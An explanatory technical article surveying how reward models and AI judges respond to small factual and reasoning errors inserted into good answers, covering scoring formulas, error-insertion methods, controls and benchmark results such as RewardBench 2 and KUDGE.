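# Sensitivity of reward models to small factual and reasoning errors inserted into good responses

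## What reward models do and what an inserted error tests

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality. Developers use these scores to train language models or to pick the best of several answers. Training does little to discourage mistakes that the reward model does not penalize. Researchers therefore insert a mistake into a good answer, change as little else as possible, and check whether the score falls. Such a mistake is called an inserted error, as opposed to a natural error, which a model makes by itself when answering.

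*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer that describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", a different phenomenon involving linked particles, lowers the score to 4.47. Keeping the wrong word and adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raises the score to 4.66.

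That reward model dates from 2024, and newer ones do better. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the one accurate answer out of four, where guessing gives 25%. A close relative of the model in the cat example scored 68.8%, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, from 2025, scored 84.6%. The three cat scores are still a convenient example of how a reward model responds to an error.

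### From preference pairs to a score

The training data for most reward models consists of pairs. For each prompt there are two answers, and a person or another model has marked one of them as better. Nobody supplies a number. To get numbers out of such data, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability of preferring answer A over answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

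$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data as probable as possible by minimizing $-\log P$ over all the pairs. The training signal from each pair is proportional to $1 - P$, so it is strong when the worse answer scores higher and weakens as the better answer's score rises above it.

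The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability, and a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself. The difference of 0.01 between the correct sentence and its one-word corruption gives the correct one a probability of about 50.2%, barely above chance. The difference of 0.18 between the longer wrong answer and the correct one gives the wrong answer a probability of about 54.5%.

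These percentages are illustrations, not the model's own probabilities. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that their models learn to predict ratings for separate attributes of an answer and then add the ratings up with fixed weights. The final sum gets no Bradley-Terry training. The model card, *URM LLaMa 3 8B*, lists weights of 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Liu and colleagues attribute the 4.66 to the answer's greater length, but this model penalizes verbosity, so length alone may not explain it. The extra clause could, for example, have added more to the score through complexity than it took away through verbosity.

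### Kinds of reward model

A classifier reward model is a language model with an added output layer. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called the hidden representation, and the added layer converts that list into a single score. The model writes no reasoning. Classifiers are still in use. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses the classifier Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to provide rewards for open-ended answers.

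A generative judge is a language model that writes a verdict or score as text, often after written reasoning. A shortcut is to ask the model whether the answer is good and use the probability of the word "yes" as the score. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) classifies the shortcut as "probability-based" and written assessments as "critique-based". Developers first used judges for evaluation but now also train models with them. For example, *RRC* (2026) compares generative judges and classifiers, trained on the same preference data, as sources of reward for the same 8-billion-parameter model.

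A process reward model scores each step of reasoning instead of the answer as a whole. If line three of a calculation contains an error, the score for that line should drop, whether or not the final answer is correct.

Some language models also contain a reward model that nobody built separately. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs directly, with no reward model in between. The result nevertheless defines an implicit reward for any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

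$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually the same model before this training, and $\beta$ is a fixed constant. An answer has a high reward if training made it more probable. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained classifiers and implicit reward models from the same starting models, on the same data and with the same loss. The implicit models relied more on the particular words in an answer, and they did worse than the classifiers when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. On new subject areas (mathematics and code) they did as well or better. Relying on particular words does not necessarily help a model detect a one-word error, because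 it can favour certain words without checking whether they are true.

### How a score reaches the language model

In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty, weighted by a constant $\lambda$, keeps the language model close to its starting point. Developers reserve reward models for tasks where they have no more reliable check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training without one, because a program could check every answer in the training set. *Rufus-Air* uses its reward model where no such check exists. If the reward model misses a factual error in an essay or an explanation, then, no other check will catch it.

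A margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the version with the error. If the margin is close to zero, training makes both versions more likely or both less likely by almost the same amount. Training to the optimum of its objective would multiply the ratio of two answers' probabilities by $e^{m/\lambda}$, where $m$ is the difference between their scores. This follows from rearranging the DPO formula. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the value that Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, the raw cat scores imply that the correct sentence would gain on its one-word corruption by a factor of about 1.2, while the longer wrong answer would gain on the correct sentence by a factor of about 37. Real training stops well short of this optimum. Developers also often rescale scores first, but rescaling enlarges the reward for the extra clause along with the penalty for the wrong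 word.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. This holds even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Training can be faster with a less accurate reward model whose scores are further apart.

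In best-of-n selection, an unchanged language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If the only candidates were the correct sentence and its one-word corruption, the correct sentence would always be selected, because it scores 4.48 and the corruption scores 4.47. But the longer wrong answer scores higher than both. Adding the clause to the corrupted sentence raised the score by 0.19, while swapping the key word lowered it by only 0.01, so in a realistic pool of candidates, such embellishments will usually determine which answer is selected.

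### What the tests measure

The margin is the most direct measure. In the cat example it is 0.01 for the short corruption and −0.18 for the long one. Reward models use different scales, so a margin of 0.5 may be large for one and trivial for another. Malik and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". They compare the gap between right and wrong answers with the spread among the right ones. If a reward model scores red above green by more than it scores green above a wrong answer, it gives too much weight to differences unrelated to correctness, whatever its scale.

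Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, and guessing gives 50%. It is usually the main figure reported and doesn't require a common scale, but it doesn't reflect the size of the margin. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gets one of the two cat pairs right, so its accuracy is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the margin on that pair were 5 instead of 0.01.

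Both measures require the correct version of the answer. In pointwise scoring, the reward model gets one answer alone, and pointwise detection is the share of faulty answers that it marks as faulty. This task is harder and often more realistic, since an answer in training seldom comes with a corrected version. The tester can ask a generative judge for a verdict, but has to choose a cut-off score for a classifier. A model that marks every answer as faulty would detect every error, so in both cases the tester also needs to report the share of sound answers wrongly marked as faulty.

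To extend the test beyond a single mistake, the tester inserts errors one at a time and records how much the score changes with each. The scores are monotonic if they never rise when another error is added. The number of errors doesn't measure severity, which is how much an error would mislead someone relying on the answer. For example, one wrong drug dose can matter more than five wrong dates.

Such figures predict a reward model's usefulness for best-of-n selection quite well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between average score on their benchmark and the quality of the answers selected from 16 candidates. For reinforcement learning, the relationship was much weaker, and a high-scoring reward model could fail if it came from a different family than the language model it was training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) similarly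 reports that the generative judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test need not train the strongest model. A good result on inserted errors is therefore best read as necessary but not sufficient for training.

### Know, register, weigh

To penalize an error, a reward model must encode the relevant fact or be able to check the reasoning step, detect that the response conflicts with that knowledge or check, and lower the score because of the conflict. If any of these fails, the score may not change when an error is inserted, though the remedy depends on which one failed.

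A reward model needs the relevant knowledge to catch an error. Some errors, such as a summary that misreports its source, are impossible to spot from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (October 2026) sorts 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. It found that giving a judge the source document raised recall (the share of errors caught) by 0.21 on average for errors whose evidence lay entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 0.10 for errors visible in the text itself.

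A model can judge reasoning by checking it, without already knowing the answer. In their work on implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The model told real cycles from false ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but could not produce a single correct cycle.

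However, a model that knows the answer to a question may not use that knowledge when grading. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven language models, now a generation or more old, answer questions and then grade other models' answers to the same questions. The models graded far better on questions they had answered correctly, but much of this advantage arose because they tended to accept whatever they read, and easy questions had more correct answers to accept. They marked between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers as correct than actually were. On individual questions, the link between answering well and grading well was weak, but it became much stronger when the researchers gave each model its own answer as a reference. The models had often had the relevant knowledge without applying it to the answer they were grading.

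Classifiers write no reasoning that could show this step, but their internal states offer some evidence. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) applied a simple linear test to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it worked through mathematics problems. The test separated correct from incorrect solutions about 80% of the time. So a language model's hidden states can contain information about errors that is not yet used in any score.

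A standard classifier is trained using only its score at the end of an answer. Its scores at earlier points are mostly noise, so they cannot show where it detected an error, even when the final score reflects one. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) added terms to the training loss that make each earlier score predict the final one. He then tested a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. The standard model's running score fluctuated throughout, while the new model's score dropped sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as the correct ones followed. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy at picking the better of two answers from their first halves rose from 52.0% to 74.3%, while accuracy on whole answers stayed at about 90%.

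A judge can notice an error and still give it too little weight in the score. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a language model that audited research write-ups into which the researchers had inserted problems. For one type of problem, the model flagged the insertion as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but the corresponding score did not fall as far as the scoring rules required. The paper proposes having the model list its findings and using a fixed rule to compute the grade.

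Gemini 3 Pro was similarly lenient towards natural errors in school mathematics. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it graded 224 solutions by high-school students, one at a time and with a marking scheme. In 64 cases its mark differed from the expert's by at least two points. The largest group of these, 26 cases, involved how severely to treat an error. The model often gave partial credit for work that followed from a miscalculation, where the marking scheme allowed none. A second human grader marked a sample of 50 solutions and never differed from the first by two points or more.

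The published weights give a rough idea of why the score barely changed in the cat example. Correctness has the largest weight of the five attributes, so a one-point drop in that rating would have lowered the corrupted sentence's score by 0.74, but the score fell by only 0.01. Unless a rise in another rating offset the loss, the correctness rating hardly changed, which means the model lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to detect the error, rather than giving correctness too little weight.

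## How errors are inserted and whether they resemble real ones

To insert an error, the tester chooses a strong answer and a type of error, makes the edit, and confirms that the new text is wrong and that nothing else changed. A slip at any step can make a reward model look more or less sensitive than it is. Even a well-made error may differ from the mistakes that language models make on their own, which are the ones a reward model has to catch in use.

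### Making a flawed copy

Two invented answers will serve as examples. One gives some basic facts about a river:

> The Danube rises in Germany's Black Forest and flows about 2,850 km to the Black Sea. It passes through four national capitals: Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade. A canal connects it to the Rhine.

The other works out whether 40 m of fencing will go round a garden 12 m long and 7 m wide:

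> The perimeter is 2 × (12 + 7) = 2 × 19 = 38 m. Since 38 is less than 40, the fencing is long enough.

| Error type | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | to the Black Sea | to the Caspian Sea |
| Changed number | about 2,850 km | about 2,350 km |
| Negated fact | A canal connects it to the Rhine | No canal connects it to the Rhine |
| Calculation slip | 2 × 19 = 38 m | 2 × 19 = 36 m |
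| Wrong formula | 2 × (12 + 7) = 38 m | 12 × 7 = 84 m |
| Invalid inference | Since 38 is less than 40 | Since both sides are shorter than 40 m |

A reader needs some knowledge of the Danube to catch any of the errors about it. Changing "four" capitals to "five" would be a much easier test, because a reader could count the names.

The calculation slip leaves the number 38 in the next sentence, so the solution contradicts itself. If the tester changes that to 36 as well, the contradiction disappears and the conclusion is still true. The wrong formula gives the garden's area instead of its perimeter. If the perimeter were 84 m, the fencing would be too short, so the tester also has to reverse the conclusion, and what began as a small edit requires rewriting most of the solution. The invalid inference leaves every number and the conclusion correct, but the reason given doesn't support the conclusion.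 A garden 30 m by 30 m also has sides shorter than 40 m, and it needs 120 m of fencing.

Carrying an error through the rest of the answer can change the result of the test. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, altered 720 solutions to mathematics problems and gave them to three generative judges. In one version they changed only the final answer. In another they replaced every occurrence of the correct value with the same wrong number, so that the working supported the wrong answer. Two of the judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, rejected many more solutions when only the final answer was wrong, but were more willing to accept a wrong answer when the working agreed with it. Part of their apparent sensitivity to wrong answers is therefore sensitivity to a mismatch between the answer and the working. A single wrong number in the middle of the working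 also clashed with the steps around it, but made no detectable difference to any of the judges.

The starting answer also needs checking. Taşaltı and colleagues started from solutions with correct final answers, but the reasoning in those solutions could still have been flawed. If a judge rejects an altered solution because of a flaw that was already there, the test wrongly counts this as a detection. Scoring the unaltered solutions as well shows how large this problem could be, and the judges accepted between 90% and 98% of them.

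### Ways to produce the wrong version

Editing by hand is laborious, but it lets a person choose a plausible error, preserve the grammar and length, and make sure the answer contains no second mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) combined automatic drafting with manual checks to insert exactly one wrong calculation or false premise into each piece of reasoning, producing 42 flawed pieces from nine problems. For questions that required looking up several documents, it used only two of its six reasoning formats because the others did not allow a clean factual edit. The Korean benchmark KUDGE also includes answers that people corrupted by hand. Small sets like these reflect the errors that a few editors happened to think of.

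Telling a language model to add errors is much faster, and it produces errors that no simple rule could. To test AI systems that review papers, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to insert 3,365 errors into 74 research papers. Some were changed signs or subscripts. Others were flaws of reasoning or method, such as drawing a conclusion about all numbers from a proof that considers only positive ones, or repeating a run with different random seeds and reporting only the best result. The FBI perturbation set, a collection of altered answers for testing generative judges, also relies on a language model.

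A model asked to insert an error may also rephrase the neighbouring sentences, lengthen the answer or write less fluently, and a reward model may respond to any of these changes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early experiments with this method, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake, or made one that nobody would plausibly make. Nguyen and colleagues reduced unwanted changes by having a program pick out the candidate passages and substitute the new text, so the model wrote only the replacement and the rest of the paper stayed the same. Even so, where the model had a choice, it altered 44% of the longest equations but only 22% of the shortest, and it changed signs or operators more often than it introduced errors of computation.

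Inserting errors by a fixed rule gives the tightest control. Taşaltı and colleagues used a program to change numbers by one or two, swap two digits or alter a single digit. These edits barely change the length or how the sentence reads, and the tester knows exactly where each error is. But the method is mostly limited to numbers and symbols, because each type of error has to be written as a rule. It also produces some errors far more often than others. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which generated faulty logical steps from templates, had to rebalance its 20,000 training examples because a few templates dominated. Some rules also leave visible signs of editing, as when Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of the working and attached the final answer to what remained.

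When an answer must draw on given sources, researchers can create an error by editing the sources instead of the answer. *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (Chang, Tomanek and colleagues, 2024) did this with a chatbot that had to summarize a list of arguments. Deleting an argument from the list left the summary with an unsupported claim, and adding one left the summary incomplete. Because the summary itself stays the same, length and fluency cannot explain a change in score. The method does not work for facts about the world, because editing a list cannot make a true claim false.

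A tester can also sample answers until a model makes an error by itself, rather than inserting one. These errors are natural by definition, but someone has to find them, and there is no corrected version of the same answer to compare with. A right answer and a wrong one to the same question will usually differ in length, order, wording and level of detail, and the wrong one may have several faults. The margin reflects all of these differences. Sampling both answers from the same model removes some of them, such as a particular developer's house style. Finding errors this way can also take many samples. In the study by Chang and colleagues, only 20% of the chatbot's summaries contained an error, even at a setting that makes the output more random, so they went on to create synthetic errors.

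### Controls for the edit itself

Suppose a tester adds a sentence to the Danube answer: "It is Europe's second-longest river, after the Rhine." The sentence is false because the longer river is the Volga. If the score falls, the false claim may be the cause, or the reward model may give lower scores to answers with extra sentences. If the score rises, the error may have had no effect, or it may have lowered the score by less than the extra detail raised it.

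A correct insertion of the same form separates these effects. The tester makes another copy with the sentence "It is Europe's second-longest river, after the Volga" and compares the two:

$$\text{effect of the error} = r(\text{answer} + \text{true sentence}) - r(\text{answer} + \text{false sentence})$$

Both copies have the extra sentence, so the effect of length and detail on the reward largely cancels. The original answer isn't needed for this comparison, but it is still useful for measuring the effect of adding a true sentence. When the error replaces existing text, the control is a correct replacement. Changing "2,850 km" to "1,770 miles" alters the text about as much as changing it to "2,350 km" does, but keeps the fact correct.

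The cat example lacks this control. A fair comparison would add the extra clause to both the correct and the wrong sentence. If the clause raised both scores equally, the margin would be 0.01, as it was for the short pair.

Pointwise tests also need unaltered answers as controls. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, examined a confidence score that a commercial system uses to decide whether to show or withhold its answers to questions about a database. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind, and the system withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error. But it also withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers when they were unaltered. The planted errors therefore raised the share withheld by 37 to 65 percentage points, a clear effect but smaller than the rates for altered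 answers alone suggest.

### How often the inserted error is not an error

An edit can also fail to produce a mistake. The new statement may happen to be true, or be vague enough to defend, or be so garbled that it resembles a typing error. The share of edits a project discards gives some idea of how common this is. *FormalRx* (2026), a project on translating mathematical statements into a formal language that a computer can check, used Claude Sonnet 4 to write about 70,000 wrong translations. About 56,000 compiled, meaning they were valid formal statements, and 52,521 of those also passed a second language model's check of the error and its label. About a quarter of the attempts were unusable, mostly because they didn't compile.

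Nguyen and colleagues filtered their errors in a similar way. A program first removed edits that changed nothing or broke the formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each remaining edit with related passages from the paper and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the new text was well formed, whether there was evidence to judge it against, whether it contradicted that evidence, and whether the change was merely cosmetic. Finally, one of the researchers examined 40 of the surviving edits, ten from each of four categories, and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors.

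| Category | Valid, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Surface edits to equations | 8 |
| False claims | 7 |
| Faulty reasoning | 9 |
| Experimental flaws | 9 |

Most of the failures were of two kinds. In some equations, the program marked only part of a number for replacement, so $5 \times 10^{-6}$ became the malformed $5 \times 10^{-12} 10^{-6}$. In other cases, the model changed an empirical claim, but nothing in the paper clearly contradicted the new version, so it was unsupported but not provably wrong.

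The overall rate is 82.5%, but with only 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 91%. The sample weighted the four categories equally, although false claims, the least reliable category, are the most common in the full set. Weighting each category's rate by its number of edits gives about 80%.

Invalid errors limit the score a detector can reach. If 17.5% of the edits are not real errors, a reviewer that flags every real error and nothing else will score 82.5%. The best system in the study, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, caught 71.6%. Its recall on the valid edits would be about 87% if it flagged none of the invalid ones, but the true figure is probably lower, since invalid edits such as a malformed exponent are easy to notice. Invalid edits reduce pairwise accuracy less. On a pair with no real error, a reward model that responds only to errors picks the designated answer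 half the time, so its overall accuracy would be 82.5% plus half of 17.5%, or about 91%. A test with this rate of invalid edits therefore cannot distinguish between reward models that score in the low nineties.

The audit covers whole research papers, where a contradiction may depend on a definition ten pages earlier. It should be easier to insert a clear error into a short factual answer. Still, the audited edits had already passed two automatic filters, so if only a language model has checked a test set, a sizeable share of its edits may well not introduce an error.

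### The factuality set of RewardBench 2

The factuality part of RewardBench 2 is a widely used source of evidence on how reward models handle factual errors. It has 475 prompts that real users typed into a chatbot. Each prompt comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Malik and colleagues collected the answers from nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Some answers were ordinary responses to the prompt, and others came from models that were also told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers used these labels to assemble the sets of four. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate answer in each set and discarded the sets where its choice didn't match GPT-4o's labels, about 30% of the total. They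 checked some of the remaining sets by hand.

To produce the answers with instructed errors, the model wrote a whole new answer containing mistakes instead of inserting them into the accurate one, so the two may differ in length, structure and style. The mistakes aren't always subtle. In a published example about the rules of cricket, one of the wrong answers describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six, which is suspicious even to someone who knows little about cricket.

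These are some of the scores on the factuality set:

| Model | Accurate answer chosen |
|---|---|
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6% |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, had the best average score across the benchmark's six parts, and on factuality it did better than much larger general-purpose models acting as judges. The scores date from 2025 and don't cover models released since. The benchmark is still in use; *Beyond Rubrics* tested generative judges on it in June 2026.

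A reward model fails an item if any of the three wrong answers outscores the right one, so these figures are lower than pairwise accuracy would be. Skywork scored 84.6%. In each item it failed, between one and three wrong answers beat the right one, so its pairwise accuracy on the same data must lie between 84.6% and about 95%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped make the labels, and only sets in which it picked the designated answer as the most accurate were kept. Yet when Malik and colleagues tested it as a judge, by asking which answer was best or by having it rate each one from 1 to 10, it preferred that answer only 73.3% of the time. Chance probably explains some of the difference, because a language model does not always give the same verdict twice. But the question had also changed from accuracy to overall quality, and a judge that can identify the most accurate answer may still think another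 is better overall.

The labelling method probably also makes the set easier. Examples with errors that GPT-4o or Claude overlooked were likely to be mislabelled or discarded, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that two strong models of the time could recognize.

Malik and colleagues also built versions of the set with only natural errors, only instructed errors, or both. Reward models did worst on the natural errors, and the researchers concluded that these models are good at detecting errors that a model made on instruction. They used both kinds in the final set, 213 natural and 269 instructed by their count, because natural errors alone would have left too few prompts. Differences between the models that wrote the answers do not seem to explain the result, since drawing all four answers from the same model or from different ones made no clear difference.

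They do not report how large the gap was. Scores on the different versions correlated above 0.85. Tests that use instructed errors can therefore rank reward models reasonably well while overstating how many errors each would catch in practice.

### The gap between inserted and natural errors

Other kinds of error detector show a similar gap between planted and natural errors. The confidence score that Venkat and Anjali studied withheld 70% to 100% of the answers with planted errors, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced itself. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so a natural error raised the chance of withholding by just 8 percentage points, compared with 37 to 65 points for a planted one. This comparison is harsher than most because the researchers planted exactly the kinds of error that the score's checks were designed to find. A simple program could detect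 four of the eight kinds every time, including queries to a table that does not exist. GPT-5.1 rarely made such mistakes. More often it misread the question or chose the wrong column, and then reported the result correctly.

Chang and colleagues found a smaller gap between synthetic and natural errors in 2024, using models that are now several generations old. They trained language models only on synthetic errors to detect unsupported claims and omissions. They measured AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. For unsupported claims, the AUC was 0.998 with synthetic errors and 0.953 with natural ones. For omissions, it was 0.986 and 0.905 respectively. The detector therefore ranked 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order for synthetic unsupported claims and 4.7% for natural ones.

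Those natural errors were clear-cut. The researchers grouped ambiguous cases separately, such as when the chatbot dropped half an argument or turned "consensus" into "unanimity". On these, the AUC fell to 0.851 for unsupported claims and 0.756 for omissions. Small distortions like these are common in real output, but a tester who wants every inserted error to be indisputable will tend to leave them out.

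However, natural errors are not harder for every detector. A simple count of words shared between the summary and its sources did better on natural unsupported claims than on synthetic ones, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.772 respectively. The same method did worse on natural omissions. Whether a test on inserted errors overstates or understates a detector's performance on natural ones, and by how much, depends on what the detector responds to.

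The gap may exist because testers insert the wrong kinds of error. Wu and colleagues tested a version of this idea while trying to teach small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They took correct worked solutions, put a wrong step into some of them, and followed it with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. The models learned to produce that phrase and the right step, but not the wrong step.

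For multiplication, the researchers studied the errors that models made and then wrote six rules to imitate them, including one for forgotten or extra carries. To test these rules, they took 100 natural errors from each of three models and generated 10,000 synthetic errors at the same point in the calculation. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors matched a synthetic one digit for digit.

The models nevertheless recognized far fewer natural errors than synthetic ones:

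| Model and task | Synthetic errors recognized | Natural errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even Qwen2.5, which still recognized most natural multiplication errors, corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of synthetic ones. In a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same mistake.

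The multiplication results suggest that a poor choice of error types doesn't explain the gap, since the models were trained on almost exactly the errors they later missed. (The researchers did not measure the match for Sudoku, where the drop was largest.) The Sudoku results count against another explanation, that checking a step is as hard as working it out, because a Sudoku move is easy to check and recognition still fell sharply. Wu and colleagues conclude that natural errors depend on their context. A rule puts a wrong digit at a random place, where the model would probably have computed the right one, so the written digit conflicts with the model's prediction. A natural error occurs where the model's own computation goes wrong, so a model that checks the step by repeating the computation may get the same wrong result and detect no conflict.

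This finding applies only partly to reward models. The models tested were not reward models. They had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and each worked on toy problems, continuing a solution of the kind it would have written itself. A reward model normally scores text by another model, which may be weaker or have different gaps in its knowledge, and in that case it can catch errors that the writer could not. The study gives no reason to expect a drop from 94% to 8% in that situation. It does show that a fair test must match where natural errors occur, as well as their types and frequencies.

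Errors written by a language model may still differ from real ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that wrote and checked their errors may share biases with the AI reviewers under test, so the inserted errors may be ones that language models tend to notice. They also inserted a median of 46 errors per paper, surely more than most papers contain. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted only four per copy, to stay closer to a typical paper, but still cautions that its error types may not match those that occur naturally.

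Wu and colleagues' explanation implies that a reward model is most likely to miss a natural error if it would have made the same mistake itself. That should happen most often when the reward model and the language model in training are built on the same base model, yet Malik and colleagues recommend this arrangement for reinforcement learning. They also found, using 977 prompts and answers from eight models, that reward models rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do. Testing whether they also overlook more of that family's factual errors would require natural errors sorted by the model that made them.

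## Wrong facts and polished style in reward models that output a single score

A classifier reward model combines everything it detects about an answer into one score. A wrong answer can therefore outscore a correct one because the model missed the error, or because the answer's polish outweighed it. To distinguish these causes, researchers first compare correct and wrong answers that are equally polished, then make the wrong answer more polished.

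### Wrong facts with everything else equal

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, tested two classifiers on Korean-language answers that a person had falsified. The answers came from KUDGE, the researchers' own benchmark, which focuses on Korean culture. They started with 106 answers that human graders had scored above four out of five, and set aside 18 unsuitable ones, such as imaginary stories. An annotator put false information into the other 88 by changing a word, rewriting a sentence or altering the argument of a whole paragraph. Three reviewers then checked the altered passages. The researchers kept the 54 answers that all three judged to be wrong and discarded the other 34 because the reviewers could not identify the error.

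Almost 40% of the edits therefore failed, even though a person wrote them and marked the altered passages. People can recognize the remaining 54 as errors when they know where to look.

The researchers then gave each model the falsified answer together with the original:

| Model | Kind | Original preferred | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generative judge | 37 of 54 | 68.5% |
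| GPT-4o | Generative judge | 36 of 54 | 66.7% |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | Classifier | 23 of 54 | 42.6% |
| FsfairX-RM-8B | Classifier | 21 of 54 | 38.9% |

Both classifiers scored below 50%, but 54 pairs are too few to show that they tended to score the false versions higher. Random guessing would pick the original 21 times or fewer in about 7% of attempts, and 23 times or fewer in about 17%. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 27% to 52% for FsfairX and 30% to 56% for OffsetBias, and both include 50%. The two results are also not independent, because both models judged the same pairs and OffsetBias-RM-8B is partly a merged copy of FsfairX. The simplest explanation is that the classifiers did not detect the errors, and the intervals rule out good detection. The judges did better than chance, since random guessing would reach 36 correct choices only about 1% of the time.

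The classifiers did well on KUDGE's 818 ordinary pairs, each with a good answer and a poor one from different language models, so an inability to read Korean does not explain their failure on the falsified pairs. FsfairX chose the good answer in 90.2% of the ordinary pairs and OffsetBias in 89.1%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o at 87.8%. A good answer usually differs from a poor one in many ways, so a classifier can choose correctly without checking any particular fact. The falsified pairs remove most of those other differences. The study does not show whether the classifiers lacked the relevant facts about Korea or failed to use them.

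In another part of KUDGE, classifiers showed a real preference for wrong answers. This part has 99 very difficult science questions, each with a right and a wrong answer from GPT-4o. Skywork-Reward-27B, a larger classifier, chose the right answer for only 9 questions in Korean and 10 in English, far too few to be explained by chance. Three smaller classifiers got between 12 and 34 right. Son and colleagues suggest that the classifiers were too small for such hard questions, but a model that could not follow the questions should get about half right. Some other feature of the wrong answers must have raised their scores. The errors were natural rather than inserted, so the two answers could differ in more than correctness.

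### One falsified answer at a time

The researchers also gave the two judges each falsified answer alone. They did not compare scores, because it was unclear how many points each error should cost. Instead they read the judges' written feedback and counted how often it identified the error:

| Size of the change | Answers | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
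| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 9 |

Each judge found only one error in six. The judges almost always missed single-word changes, which most resemble small inserted errors, but found most of the changes to whole paragraphs. There were only seven whole-paragraph changes, so the exact detection rates for them are unreliable.

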